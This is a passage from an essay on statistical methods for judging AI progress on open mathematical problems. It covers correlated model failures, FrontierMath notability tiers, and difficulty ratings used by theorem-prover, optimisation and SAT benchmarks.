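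The estimate of p is reliable only if the data extend far enough for the curve to level off, and Astra's data don't. Of its 14 successful attempts, ten cost less than $300, but the other four cost $363, $405, $617 and $1,384. A large "never" group and a long tail of expensive solutions would look the same at these budgets. Even a good fit would not identify the impossible conjectures because, according to the tutorial, the model describes proportions of a population, and an individual's cure status remains unknown.

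A cure model works better when researchers can observe which group each case belongs to. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) uses one to decide when an AI agent should hand over a task to a stronger model. One part of it estimates whether the stronger model would succeed at all, and another estimates how much risk of failure should build up before the handover. The researchers can fit the first part directly because they know whether the stronger model succeeded on each task in their data. To do the same for open problems, they would need to know whether any future system will ever solve each one.

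### Overlap between different systems

Each of these methods describes a single system, so it seems natural to compare several systems. Ecologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. With n₁ and n₂ fish in the two batches and m fish in both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

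In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, with 26 in common. Together they passed 82, and the formula gives an estimate of 61 × 47/26, or about 110, tasks that systems like these could pass. The method can't be applied to FrontierMath Erdős, because four of the five models solved nothing, so no two models solved the same problem.

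The formula assumes that being in one batch doesn't affect the chance of being in the other. Epoch AI's results from October 2025 allow a test of this assumption. GPT-5 had solved 134 problems, ChatGPT Agent had solved 142, and other systems had solved 13 that neither of them had, bringing the total to 165. GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent had therefore solved 152 between them, with 124 in common. Capture–recapture gives 134 × 142/124, or about 153 solvable problems, which would leave only about one for other systems to solve, but they had already solved 13.

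The estimate is too low because problems that are easy for one model tend to be easy for the other, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of human-written puzzles with community-checked answers, measures the strength of this effect. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of the 193 puzzles that nine models all completed without technical errors, but it failed 73% of the ones that GPT-6.1 had failed.

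These rates also imply that a second model's failure adds little evidence that a puzzle is unsolvable. On a solvable puzzle, Opus 5.5 has a 28% chance of failing, so its failure alone would multiply the odds that the puzzle is unsolvable by 1/0.28, or about 3.6. If GPT-6.1 has already failed, that chance rises to 73%, and the multiplier drops to 1/0.73, or about 1.4. An evaluator who treated the two failures as independent would count the second as much stronger evidence than it is, and the error would grow with each additional model.

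The maximum score on these 193 puzzles is known, because people had found answers to all of them. Four of the nine models solved 139, 131, 127 and 110 puzzles. If their failures were independent, we would expect those four to miss only two or three puzzles in common. In fact, all nine models missed the same 17 solvable puzzles.

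## Do difficulty classes tell us which open problems will be solved first?

Evaluators learn so little about a single problem from repeated failure that they usually sort open problems by difficulty before anyone attempts them. If these difficulty classes were reliable, AI would solve most of the lower classes before it reached the higher ones, and the class it had reached would measure its ability even if nobody knew how many problems were solvable. The order in which problems were solved in 2026 was much messier. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, although 51 of the 68 far less famous conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős had still been unsolved three weeks earlier.

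### How people sort open problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems has four notability tiers, which Epoch AI defines mainly by who would care about a solution:

| Tier | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old and at least two independent teams have worked on it. It has links to broader questions but is no large research programme's priority. |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work addressed problems of this quality. Few people outside the subfield would take much interest. |
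| Major advance | A typical researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would notice the solution and probably make time to understand its outline. |
| Breakthrough | A typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the solution, which might be among the year's best results in all of mathematics. |

Only the lowest tier's criterion mentions how hard anyone has tried, but people tend to read the tiers as levels of difficulty. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote of problems "at a given difficulty level" when they launched the pilot version, and Romik refers to the "highest difficulty classification" in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*.

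Contributors to the pilot estimated difficulty separately. They guessed how many mathematicians had made a serious attempt, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to work full time for a 50% chance of success, with answers ranging from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Many warned that their time estimates might be no better than noise.

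According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős offered a token $10 or $25 for solutions to some of his problems and up to thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. A large prize therefore doesn't necessarily mean he thought a problem was difficult. The amounts also reflect only one mathematician's opinion, from 1996 or earlier.

Bloom's selection for FrontierMath Erdős is a more recent attempt to sort the same material. He picked 65 of the 652 problems then open on his website, and he and Adamczewski turned them into 68 conjectures. He chose problems whose solutions, if a person had found them, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field, and he set no upper limit on difficulty. His list includes many problems with large prizes and many with none, but omits some with large prizes, so his judgement clearly differs from Erdős's.

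AI models can rate problems too. In UQ, o4-mini's estimates of how likely an expert was to find each answer helped decide which questions to keep. Because UQ discarded the questions with unsuitable ratings, its results can't show whether systems would have solved those sooner than the ones it kept. A model's rating probably also depends on human opinion, because models learn from text in which mathematicians call problems hard or easy.

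### Problems that few people have tried

A problem can be open because it is hard or because hardly anyone has worked on it. If each serious attempt by an expert had a 20% chance of success, a problem would still be open after four independent attempts 41% of the time (0.8⁴), but after 50 attempts only about once in 70,000. A problem that 50 experts have failed to solve is therefore almost certainly much harder than the 20% figure implies, while four failures would be unsurprising. Real attempts are less independent than this because experts in one field tend to try the same methods, but the number of attempts still matters a great deal.

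Bloom criticised using the whole Erdős problems website as a benchmark before he helped to build one from its problems. The problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much work people have put into them. Many of those that AI solved had been obscure, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Anyone who assumed a problem was hard because it had been open since the 1970s would have overrated these successes.

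Adamczewski and Bloom name three clear exceptions: problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183. All three were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers and partial results, so neglect can't explain why they were still open. Adamczewski and Bloom call AI's solution of these problems a "watershed moment".

Even a famous problem can lose attention, however, and a label meant to describe its difficulty can help keep it open. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested to Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. The article was about an AI proof that certain networks can be covered twice with at most eight loops. The proof needed surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods that people had already tried.

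Someone who doesn't know a problem's reputation may have an advantage in solving it. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem without knowing its history. Experts, including Jared Lichtman of Stanford, had got stuck on it. ChatGPT produced what looked like a correct solution, and Price sent it to Barreto, an occasional collaborator.

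AI companies also tend to choose important problems to work on. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI began work on the Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026 because it had heard rumours that two of them had been solved. The Navier–Stokes problem thus received an expensive, dedicated search that no company would have paid for to answer a minor question, and OpenAI's agents solved it while many minor questions were still open. If difficulty classes measure importance, AI companies will tend to work on the top class first.

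### Six solutions and their tiers

The problem pages of FrontierMath: Open Problems allow a small test of the notability tiers. Six of the solved problems are spread over three of them:

| Problem | Tier | Credit | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hypergraphs without a certain pattern | Moderately interesting | AI | New construction |
| A genus-2 curve with torsion of prime order 31 or more | Moderately interesting | AI | Existing curve, found online |
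| An elliptic curve of rank 30 or more | Moderately interesting | Human + AI | New curve |
| A description of a 2-adic Galois group | Solid result | AI | New description |
| A polynomial with symmetry group M23 | Major advance | People with AI's help | New polynomial |
| An election with no fair committee | Major advance | Human + AI | Proof that there is none |

Three of these six solutions are in the lowest tier and none is in the highest, breakthroughs, as one would expect if the tiers followed difficulty. But six solutions are too few to establish that. The blogger extrasmall0 counted 4, 5, 3 and 3 problems in the pilot's four tiers, from lowest to highest. If breakthroughs still make up a fifth of the list, six solutions picked at random would include no breakthroughs about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

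The order of the solutions supports the tiers even less. The hypergraph problem was solved first. Claude Fable 5 produced the 2-adic description on 9 June 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol found the genus-2 curve on 30 July. Epoch AI recorded the M23 solution on 11 August, and the elliptic curve appeared on 20 August. Among these five problems, seven pairs span different tiers. The lower-tier problem was solved first in four of those pairs and the higher-tier problem in three, which is barely better than chance. The dates also depend on when people gave each problem to a model, which varied.

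Difficulty classes may carry information even if they predict the order within such pairs poorly. Suppose that each new generation of models has a 20% chance of solving any given problem in a lower class and a 10% chance in a higher one. The lower-class problem will then be solved first 64% of the time, the higher-class problem 29% of the time, and both will be solved by the same generation 7% of the time. Even a twofold difference in the chance of a solution is therefore a weak guide to which of two problems will be solved first. With 20 problems in each class, however, the first generation would solve, on average, four in the lower class and two in the higher.

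The genus-2 item was moderately interesting as mathematics but very easy as a task, at least for a system with web access. It asked for a curve with an associated point that gives zero when added to itself p times, for some prime p of at least 31. According to Epoch AI's *A Genus 2 Curve over the Rationals with a Rational Torsion Point*, a suitable curve was already in a public database, but nobody had checked it for this property. GPT-5.6 Sol found the curve by searching during a test on the eve of the release.

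The 2-adic problem may also have been easier than it looked. The problem was to describe a group that records the symmetries of all the number systems one can build in a certain way on the 2-adic numbers, in which divisibility by 2 determines size. Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q_2* notes that mathematicians already had such a description for every prime other than 2. David Roe, who proposed the problem, had suggested that the main difficulty was the probable messiness of the answer. A long, messy calculation is less of an obstacle for a model than for a person.

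### When a lower tier seems harder

Tiers can also mislead because they contain different shares of unsolvable items. Suppose that a benchmark has two tiers of 20 problems, and that a system is better at the lower tier:

| | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 | 20 |
| Unsolvable items | 10 | 2 |
| Solvable items | 10 | 18 |
| Share of solvable items that the system solves | 60% | 50% |
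| Items solved | 6 | 9 |
| Score | 30% | 45% |

An evaluator who sees only the scores would conclude that the lower tier is harder for AI, even though the system is more likely to solve the solvable items in that tier. A perfect system would widen the gap, scoring 50% in the lower tier and 90% in the higher one. In general, a tier's score is a(1 − u), where u is the share of its items that are unsolvable and a is the share of its solvable items that the system solves. If 50% of the lower tier and 10% of the higher tier are unsolvable, the lower tier will look easier only if its a is more than 1.8 times the higher tier's.

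These shares are invented, but solvability does vary between problems and does not follow notability. Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rated the M23 problem a major advance and put the chance that it was solvable as stated at 95–99%, compared with a target of 80% for the pilot. It also estimated that 5–10 mathematicians had seriously tried to solve it and that an expert would need 3–12 months. The problem therefore ranked near the top for notability, in the middle for difficulty, and among the most likely to be solvable.

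The committee problem was also classed as a major advance, but it turned out to be impossible. Each voter approves some of the candidates for a committee. A committee is unfair if some group of voters could take its proportional share of the seats and fill them with candidates so that everyone in the group approves of more of these candidates than of the committee's members. The task was to construct an election in which every possible committee is unfair. Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* reports that Becker, Greger and Peters proved that no such election exists, and credited GPT-6 Astra with the main idea after a long interactive session.

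Epoch AI marks the problem as solved even though the verifier could never have accepted a submission. This is reasonable as a record of what AI has contributed, but it means that the number of "solved" problems in a tier can include some that are not counted in the reachable maximum. Dividing the number solved by that maximum could therefore give more than 100%.

### The first solution and its missing tier

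The hypergraph problem was the first on the list that AI solved, and it is no longer listed. A hypergraph is a network whose links can join more than two points, and the task was to build large ones that avoid a certain pattern. Barreto and Price obtained a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. In Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, who contributed the problem, called the solution exciting. He had wondered whether the same approach might work but found it hard to carry out.

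Brian's earlier rating held up well. According to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, he had classed the problem as moderately interesting and expected a solution to be publishable in a standard specialist journal. After the problem was solved, he planned to write up the solution for publication. On 31 July 2026, Epoch AI nevertheless removed the problem from the benchmark, saying that it fell below the minimum standard for notability regardless of what the AI solution contained.

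The conjecture's age is a plausible reason for the removal that doesn't depend on hindsight. It came from a 2019 paper by Brian and Paul Larson, so it was only seven years old, and the lowest tier now requires ten. But Epoch AI does not seem to apply that limit strictly, since the committee problem dates from 2017 and is still listed as a major advance at nine years old. Age alone therefore can't explain why only the conjecture was removed.

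Lowering ratings in this way affects the tiers unequally, because a downgraded breakthrough stays on the list as a major advance, while editors remove a downgraded moderately interesting problem. Removing the hypergraph problem cuts the number of solutions in the table's lowest tier from three to two, the same number as for major advances. The current list therefore shows less of a tendency for problems in lower tiers to be solved first.

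Epoch AI tried to limit such revisions. When several tiers seemed plausible for a problem, it chose the lowest, because downgrading a problem after its solution would be disappointing. This protects readers from inflated announcements, but it also puts some potentially important problems in the lower tiers, which blurs the difference between tiers. Bloom thinks he may have to revise his view of how difficult some of the problems are, since mathematicians have often misjudged a problem's difficulty until somebody found a simple proof.

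### Human difficulty and machine difficulty

Even a perfect ranking of how hard problems are for people might not give the order in which AI solves them. Bloom explains that mathematicians specialise so narrowly that many gaps remain between areas they already understand, and that AI has been very good at filling these gaps. For example, Quanta Magazine describes how OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant part of mathematics. The hard part for a person is knowing both fields well enough to see the connection, which is easier for a model trained on a wide range of work in both.

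Mathematical records offer some of the sharpest contrasts between expected and actual progress. The rank of an elliptic curve measures how many independent points with rational coordinates it has. In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement in eighteen years. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* records that in August 2026 Claude, Alpöge and Ava Howell posted curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within three days of each other, although past effort had suggested that each improvement would take a generation.

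A new generation of models can also suddenly bring a problem within reach, even though the problem's difficulty tier stays the same. After Barreto and Price's success, Epoch AI gave other models four attempts each at the hypergraph problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each solved it twice and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, making 5 successes in 12 attempts. The slightly older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, together with Kimi K2.5 Thinking, failed in all 12 of theirs. If the two groups were equally capable, the chance that all five successes would come from the newer models would be about 2%.

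Bloom predicts that solutions will come in batches, because each new model makes new classes of problem tractable and then little happens until the next model. His classes are kinds of mathematics that suit a model, and a class can include problems from different tiers. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked M23 and the Hadamard matrix of order 668 as solved on successive days, and the elliptic curve followed eight days later. M23 was a major advance and the elliptic curve was only moderately interesting, but all three problems required an explicit object that a computer could check.

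The form of a problem's answer might therefore be a better guide than the problem's importance. Romik suggested something similar in his commentary, where he predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year but expected breakthroughs to have fairly short proofs and to consist mostly of counterexamples and rare objects. Several of the year's best-known results fit this description, including the unit distance result. Alpöge also used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 according to Fortune (2026).

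Other results fit less well with a tendency towards counterexamples. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, lists the ten solutions that OpenAI published on 1 August. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, but also new upper bounds on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions, which have to hold for every possible packing. Astra solved five conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős across its attempts, proving three and disproving two. The Riemann hypothesis, another general statement, turned out to be true. The tendency may well have existed early in 2026, but by November it was no longer much of a restriction.

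### How long conjectures used to stay open

The simplest difficulty class is a problem's age, which researchers had studied before AI began solving open problems. In *On the Distribution of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures*, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette (2012) measured how long conjectures waited for a proof. Their data were compatible with the simplest possible model, in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being proved in any year, for an average wait of 100 years. They did not trust this as a forecast because the data were few and incomplete, and because the large growth in the number of mathematicians over the centuries hid any underlying pattern.

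The research group AI Impacts made a similar estimate in *Resolutions of Mathematical Conjectures over Time* (2020), using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. It fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, which means that about half the conjectures were still open after 117 years and that each had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in a given year. A constant 1% chance would give a half-life of 69 years. Both estimates probably make the waits look too long because they rely on conjectures that people still remember, and a question that someone settles within a month seldom becomes known as a conjecture.

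If every conjecture had the same constant chance of being solved each year, a conjecture's age would not help predict when it will be solved. Age becomes informative when the chances differ. Suppose half of all conjectures have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. The average for new conjectures is 2.75%. After 50 years, about 8% of the first group and 78% of the second are still open. The second group then makes up nine tenths of the open conjectures, and the average chance has dropped to 0.9%. On these assumptions, an old conjecture is less likely to be solved soon than a new one.

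The calculation requires each problem's rate to stay the same, but AI has changed those rates. If a conjecture had a low rate because nobody looked at it, that reason no longer applies once somebody runs a model on every problem in a list, as OpenAI did with thousands of problems for its October release.

Past progress on Hadamard matrices would have been a poor basis for forecasting when the next orders would be solved. The smallest order for which nobody knew a matrix was 268 until 1985, 428 until 2005, and 668 until 2026. Nechita (2026) recounts in *New Hadamard matrices* that Alpöge announced matrices for all the missing orders up to 2000 at the same time as the one for 668. Alpöge described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. Given the two gaps of about twenty years, one might have expected the next missing order, 716, to remain unsolved until the 2040s.

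The last sporadic group also took longer than progress on the others suggested. *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q*, by Huang, Jackson and colleagues, reports that the other 25 were shown to be Galois groups over Q between 1984 and 1989. A forecast based on that pace would have put the result for M23 at about 1990, 36 years too early. The last member of a family is often the one that the usual methods can't handle, so the dates when the others were solved are a poor guide to when it will be.

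The historical rate still helps show how unusual 2026 has been. At 1% a year, we would expect about 0.17 solutions among 68 conjectures in three months. People and AI systems solved 17 between August and 29 October, a hundred times as many. The comparison is rough because Bloom's conjectures are not the ones in the historical studies, but no plausible difference between the two sets would explain a factor of a hundred.

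Calendar time is now a poor unit for such forecasts. The number of serious attempts by current systems would be more informative, and it has little to do with a problem's age. The amount of human effort is also changing. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying because he saw no point once AI had started to solve them. If others also stop, a problem that is still open in ten years will have had a decade of attempts by AI but fewer years of attempts by people.

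### What expert classes are still good for

Experts can sort problems by difficulty when the classes are far apart. GPT-5.5 solved 26% of the conjectures in *OEIS Open* on a budget of $50 each, but none of Bloom's 68 on a budget of $300 each. If Bloom's conjectures had been equally tractable, the chance of 68 failures would have been about one in a billion. Part of the difference arises because sequence conjectures are easier to handle in Lean, but Bloom's judgement probably contributed too.

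However, the problems on Bloom's list have not stayed open longer than the others on the website. A quarter of his 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October. If the roughly 590 open problems he left out had been solved at the same rate, the site would have gained nearly 150 solutions. Its total rose by only 11, from 565 in the count that Quanta Magazine published to 576 on 17 October. The site may have been slow to process OpenAI's papers from earlier that month, so this isn't good evidence that Bloom's problems were easier. More likely, people paid more attention to a short list of important conjectures. Bloom seems to have been right that these problems were harder for a given system on a given budget, but harder problems can still be solved sooner if they get more attention.

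Besiroglu and colleagues defend the notability tiers on more modest grounds. They describe the benchmark as "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems, much as scientists register hypotheses before an experiment. Without such a record, people can dismiss a problem as trivial once AI has solved it, or present a trivial one as a major discovery. They recommend drawing conclusions about whole classes of problems, such as that AI has solved several moderately interesting problems but has yet to produce a major advance. That was a fair summary in the spring of 2026, but the solutions to M23 and the committee problem have since made it out of date. Without the tiers, the benchmark would have shown only that AI had solved more problems.

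They also listed in advance the circumstances that would make a success less impressive, and several have occurred. They warned that people might do part of the work, as happened with M23, and that an existing result might already contain most of a solution, as with the genus-2 curve. They also warned that a company might succeed mainly by using enormous computing power, that a verifier might accept something weaker than the contributor intended, and that AI might be unusually good at problems with checkable answers. Because these caveats were public before the first solution, a reader can apply them to the genus-2 curve without seeming to change the standard after the fact.

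This defence works best for solved problems. A solution to a problem that experts had rated as a major advance is evidence of a major advance, even if the tier is a poor measure of difficulty. An unsolved tier is much harder to interpret, since its problems may be hard, neglected or impossible. Evaluators could test the tiers properly by publishing all attempts, including failures, made by the same systems on the same budget, and by separately estimating the share of unsolvable problems in each tier.

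## Can difficulty be rated from the results of solvers instead?

Since the 1990s, developers of theorem provers, optimisation programs and logic solvers have tested their software on shared libraries that include many unsolved problems. Most of these programs work by systematic search rather than by learning from text. The libraries' maintainers rate a problem's difficulty by which programs have solved it, so they don't need experts to judge it.

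### Ratings for theorem provers

TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) tests automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for a formal proof without human help. It dates from 1993, and its latest release came out on 8 November 2026. Each problem has a difficulty rating. According to *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025), 0.00 means easy, 0.01 to 0.99 means difficult, and 1.00 means that no prover has solved the problem.

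The maintainers calculate the ratings in three steps:

1. They run the available provers on the problems and group problems of the same logical form, because a prover can be good at one form and poor at another.
2. Within each group, they discard a prover if another one solves everything it solves and more. Otherwise a crowd of weak provers would make every problem look hard.
3. The rating is the share of the remaining provers that fail. If ten provers remain and three fail, the rating is 0.30.

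One problem, GRP194+1, is a small exercise in algebra. In a set with an associative multiplication, an element z is a left zero if z times anything is z. The task is to prove that if a map φ respects multiplication and reaches every element of a second set, then φ(z) is a left zero there. A person can do this in one line: every element of the second set is φ(f) for some f, and φ(z)φ(f) = φ(zf) = φ(z). The problem's rating has nevertheless moved a long way:

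| TPTP release | Rating of GRP194+1 |
|---|---|
| 2.1.0 | 0.00 |
| 2.2.1 | 0.33 |
| 2.4.0 | 0.12 |
| 3.7.0 | 0.29 |
| 5.3.0 | 0.50 |
| 7.3.0 | 0.10 |
| 7.4.0 | 0.25 |
| 7.5.0 | 0.22 |

In TPTP's full history for this problem, the rating rose 15 times and fell 16 times. A rating can rise when a new prover joins the comparison. Suppose one of four provers fails on a problem, for a rating of 0.25. A fifth prover is then added because it solves another problem that none of the four could, but it fails on the first one. The rating rises to 2/5, or 0.40, although the problem is the same and the provers as a group have become stronger.

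A solved problem can later appear unsolved. In one group of problems, provers solved 23 fewer in release 7.5.0 than in the previous release, apparently because changes to the software had side effects. Researchers who want to measure progress therefore also use a version of the rating that can only fall.

A problem can be rated 1.00 even when its answer is known. The Robbins problem, for example, is whether a short list of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. A specialised prover called EQP showed in 1996 that it is. According to the proof's input file, at the University of New Mexico, the search takes about a week on a computer of that time. In 2023 the problem still had a TPTP rating of 1.00, because no general-purpose prover had solved it.

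TPTP records what people know in a separate status. TPTP's *SZS Ontology* uses "Unknown" when nobody has established the answer for a particular problem file, and "Open" when nobody has established it for the underlying question. One question can have several files with different axioms. If a file omits an axiom that the known proof uses, mathematicians may know that the theorem is true but not whether it follows from that file's axioms.

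Two other kinds of label would be useful for benchmarks of open problems. The first is "NoConsequence", which means that a conjecture holds in some structures that satisfy the axioms and fails in others. The continuum hypothesis would get this label with ZFC as the axioms. TPTP counts NoConsequence as a successful result, but a prove-or-disprove benchmark has no way to accept it. The second kind gives the reason a problem has no answer yet, and includes "GaveUp", "NotTried" and "ResourceOut". All 66 of GPT-6 Astra's unsuccessful attempts in the official run of FrontierMath Erdős would count as ResourceOut, because they ended at the spending limit.

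### Easy, hard and open optimisation problems

MIPLIB is a library for mixed-integer programming, in which a program has to find the cheapest or most profitable plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints. Some of the quantities must be whole numbers, since an airline can't fly half a plane. Each test problem is called an instance. MIPLIB sorts instances into three classes:

- **Easy:** a commercial solver can solve it within an hour.
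- **Hard:** someone has solved it, but not under those conditions.
- **Open:** nobody knows the optimal solution.

The MIPLIB change log shows how instances move between classes. The instance ns1663818 went from open to hard after a solver ran on it for about ten days. Another, vpphard2, went from hard to easy when a newer solver solved it in two minutes. The instance berlin_5_8_0 became easy after a 55-minute run on 48 processor threads, and would have remained hard on a slightly slower machine. The log also lists corrections to the recorded optimal values of two instances, so an instance labeled "solved" could still have a wrong answer in the key.

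Open instances aren't necessarily the most difficult, because an open instance may need only the right technique, as some of the Erdős problems did. In July 2018, MIPLIB moved two instances straight from open to easy, skipping the middle class. Nobody had known their optimal solutions before, but a commercial solver could now find them within an hour.

Of the 134 instances in the 2010 edition of MIPLIB that began without a proven optimum, 70 were still open at the end of 2018. In April 2024, an update to the 2017 edition moved 30 instances from hard to easy and recorded better solutions, not proven optimal, for 44 others. The three classes can't show these improved solutions, because an instance stays open however much its best solution improves.

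### Measuring the room left without the answer

Optimisation solvers can show this progress because they look for better solutions and also prove limits, called bounds, that no solution can beat. The optimum must lie between the best solution found and the proven bound.

A small example shows how this works. A van can carry 10 kg, and there are four crates to choose from:

| Crate | Weight | Value |
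|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | $66 |
| B | 5 kg | $50 |
| C | 5 kg | $45 |
| D | 4 kg | $32 |

Crates B and C fit together and are worth $95, so the best load is worth at least that much. To find an upper bound, the solver allows crates to be cut into pieces. The best load is then A and four fifths of B, worth $106. No load of whole crates can be worth more, because the easier problem also allows every such load. The optimum is therefore between $95 and $106, so a better load than B and C can gain at most $11, or about 12%.

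Next, the solver finds that A and D together are worth $98, which reduces the possible gain to $8. It then checks loads without A and loads with A. Without A, the best load is worth $95 even if the solver can cut up crates. With A, only 4 kg is left, so D is the only other crate that fits and the total is $98. The bound drops to $98, the same as the best solution, which proves that solution is optimal.

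For a real instance, the best known solution and the proven bound can differ for years, but the gap between them still limits how much anyone can improve on that solution. Sometimes the bound is obvious from the start. The instance pb-market-split8-70-4 belongs to a family of problems about dividing customers between two sales divisions so that the totals come as close as possible to set targets. The deviation from the targets can't be negative, so zero is a bound, and a solution that reaches it needs no separate proof that it is optimal. In 2024 MIPLIB recorded a solution with a value of 0.0 and classed the instance as hard.

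The measured gap can be too wide if the best solution found so far is missing from the library's records. MIRPLib, a library of ship-routing problems, reported in 2018 that MIPLIB had classed four of its instances as open and listed values for them that were "vastly inferior" to those on MIRPLib's own website. The four instances did lack a proof of optimality, but much of the measured gap was due to MIPLIB's incomplete records. The bounds were still valid, since they don't depend on which solutions have been recorded.

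### Scoring instances whose status nobody knows

SAT solvers, which engineers use to check circuits and software, take a formula whose variables can be true or false and must either find values that satisfy it or show that none exist. In its 2009 guidelines, the SAT Competition asked contributors to label each formula "satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown", so it accepted formulas whose answers were unknown.

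A solver that reports a formula as satisfiable can supply the satisfying values, which take very little time to check. A report that no values work is harder to check. The rules of the SAT Competition (2013) disqualified a solver for such a report if another solver had proved the formula satisfiable. A wrong report could therefore go unnoticed if no other solver found satisfying values. The rules for the 2026 main track, in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, require a checkable certificate for either answer, so a wrong report can be caught without another solver's result.

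Under the same rules, a solver's score is the total time it took on the formulas it solved, plus twice the time limit for each formula it failed to solve. The lowest score wins. The limit is 5,000 seconds, so each failure adds 10,000 seconds to the score, whether or not the formula's status is known.

Formulas that no solver can solve therefore don't affect the ranking. Suppose that a competition has 400 formulas and every solver fails on 100 of them, which adds a million seconds to every total. If two solvers have totals of 1.2 million and 1.4 million seconds, the difference of 200,000 seconds comes entirely from the other 300 formulas. The ratio between the totals is misleading, though, because the second total is only 17% higher than the first but would be twice as high without the 100 unsolved formulas.

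Another scoring rule based difficulty on the competition's results. In SAT-Race (2008), a smaller event, the speed points available for a formula were a fixed amount divided by the number of solvers that solved it. A formula that only one solver solved was worth ten times as many speed points as one that ten solved. A formula that nobody solved gave no points, so the organisers didn't have to decide how hard it was.

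Some organisers left out unknown items. SAT-Race (2006) used only formulas that at least one of the previous year's ten best solvers had solved. A perfect score is therefore possible, but the test can't show whether a new solver can do something that none of its predecessors could. SMT-COMP, a competition for solvers that also handle arithmetic and other theories, excluded items of unknown status too. When a participant questioned this, Weber (2016) replied in *SMT-COMP 2016* that including them would significantly affect the scoring rules and the size of the competition.

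In the same discussion, *SMT-COMP 2016* (Clark, 2016) proposed two kinds of evidence for changing an item's status: agreement between two established solvers, and a certificate that anyone could check independently. The certificate is stronger evidence, because two solvers can share a mistake.

Every formula in a SAT competition has an answer that a long enough search would find, because n variables have only 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. An answer is "unknown" only because nobody has finished the computation. The guarantee of an answer is a large advantage over lists of open conjectures, since a conjecture about infinitely many numbers may have no proof or disproof.

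### Why an unsolved item has no finite difficulty

TPTP's rating treats a failure by a strong prover in the same way as one by a weaker prover that stayed in the comparison. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. As Michigan Tech's *Item Response Theory* explains, it relates the log-odds of a correct answer to both quantities. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the chance that a system of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

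1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

If θ equals b, the chance is 50%. If θ is 2 higher, it is 88%, and if θ is 2 lower, it is 12%.

When every system attempts every item, the model ranks the items in the same order as the share of systems that failed. The model is more useful when different systems have attempted different items. Suppose half of a group of systems with ability 2 solve one item, and half of a group with ability 0 solve another. Both items have a failure rate of 50%, but the model estimates their difficulties as 2 and 0.

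The method doesn't work for an item that nobody has solved. Suppose five systems of ability 0 all fail. If the item's difficulty b is 0, the chance of five failures is (1/2)⁵, or 3%. It rises to 53% if b is 2, 91% if b is 4, and over 99.9% if b is 10. A higher difficulty always fits the failures better, so the best estimate is infinite. If one of the five systems had solved the item, the best estimate of b would be finite, at ln 4, or about 1.4.

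*Extreme scores*, from the documentation of Winsteps, a program that fits the Rasch model, explains that the program drops such items while it estimates the rest. It also drops systems that solved nothing or everything, then repeats the process because each removal can create new extreme scores. On the official results of FrontierMath Erdős, this would remove the 66 conjectures that no model solved and the four models that solved none, leaving only Astra and the two conjectures it solved. Astra would then have a perfect score and be dropped too, so no data would remain.

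Adding a prior assumption about how difficult items tend to be does give a finite answer. In the example of five failures, suppose that difficulties follow a bell curve centred on 0. The most probable difficulty then depends heavily on how wide the curve is:

| Standard deviation of the assumed difficulties | Most probable difficulty | Implied chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 24% |
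| 3 | 2.7 | 6% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 1% |

Each row has the same five failures, so the whole difference comes from the assumption. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* justifies assuming only a moderate difficulty on the grounds that nobody would have put an item on the test without believing it to be relevant. An item that everyone fails is then probably only slightly harder than the hardest item that someone solved. This assumption is sensible for a school exam, whose author knows the answers and roughly what the pupils can do, but poor for a list of open problems, because the people who chose them don't know whether they can be solved. An unsolvable item would get the same finite difficulty as a solvable one with the same record of failures.

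### What carries over to open conjectures

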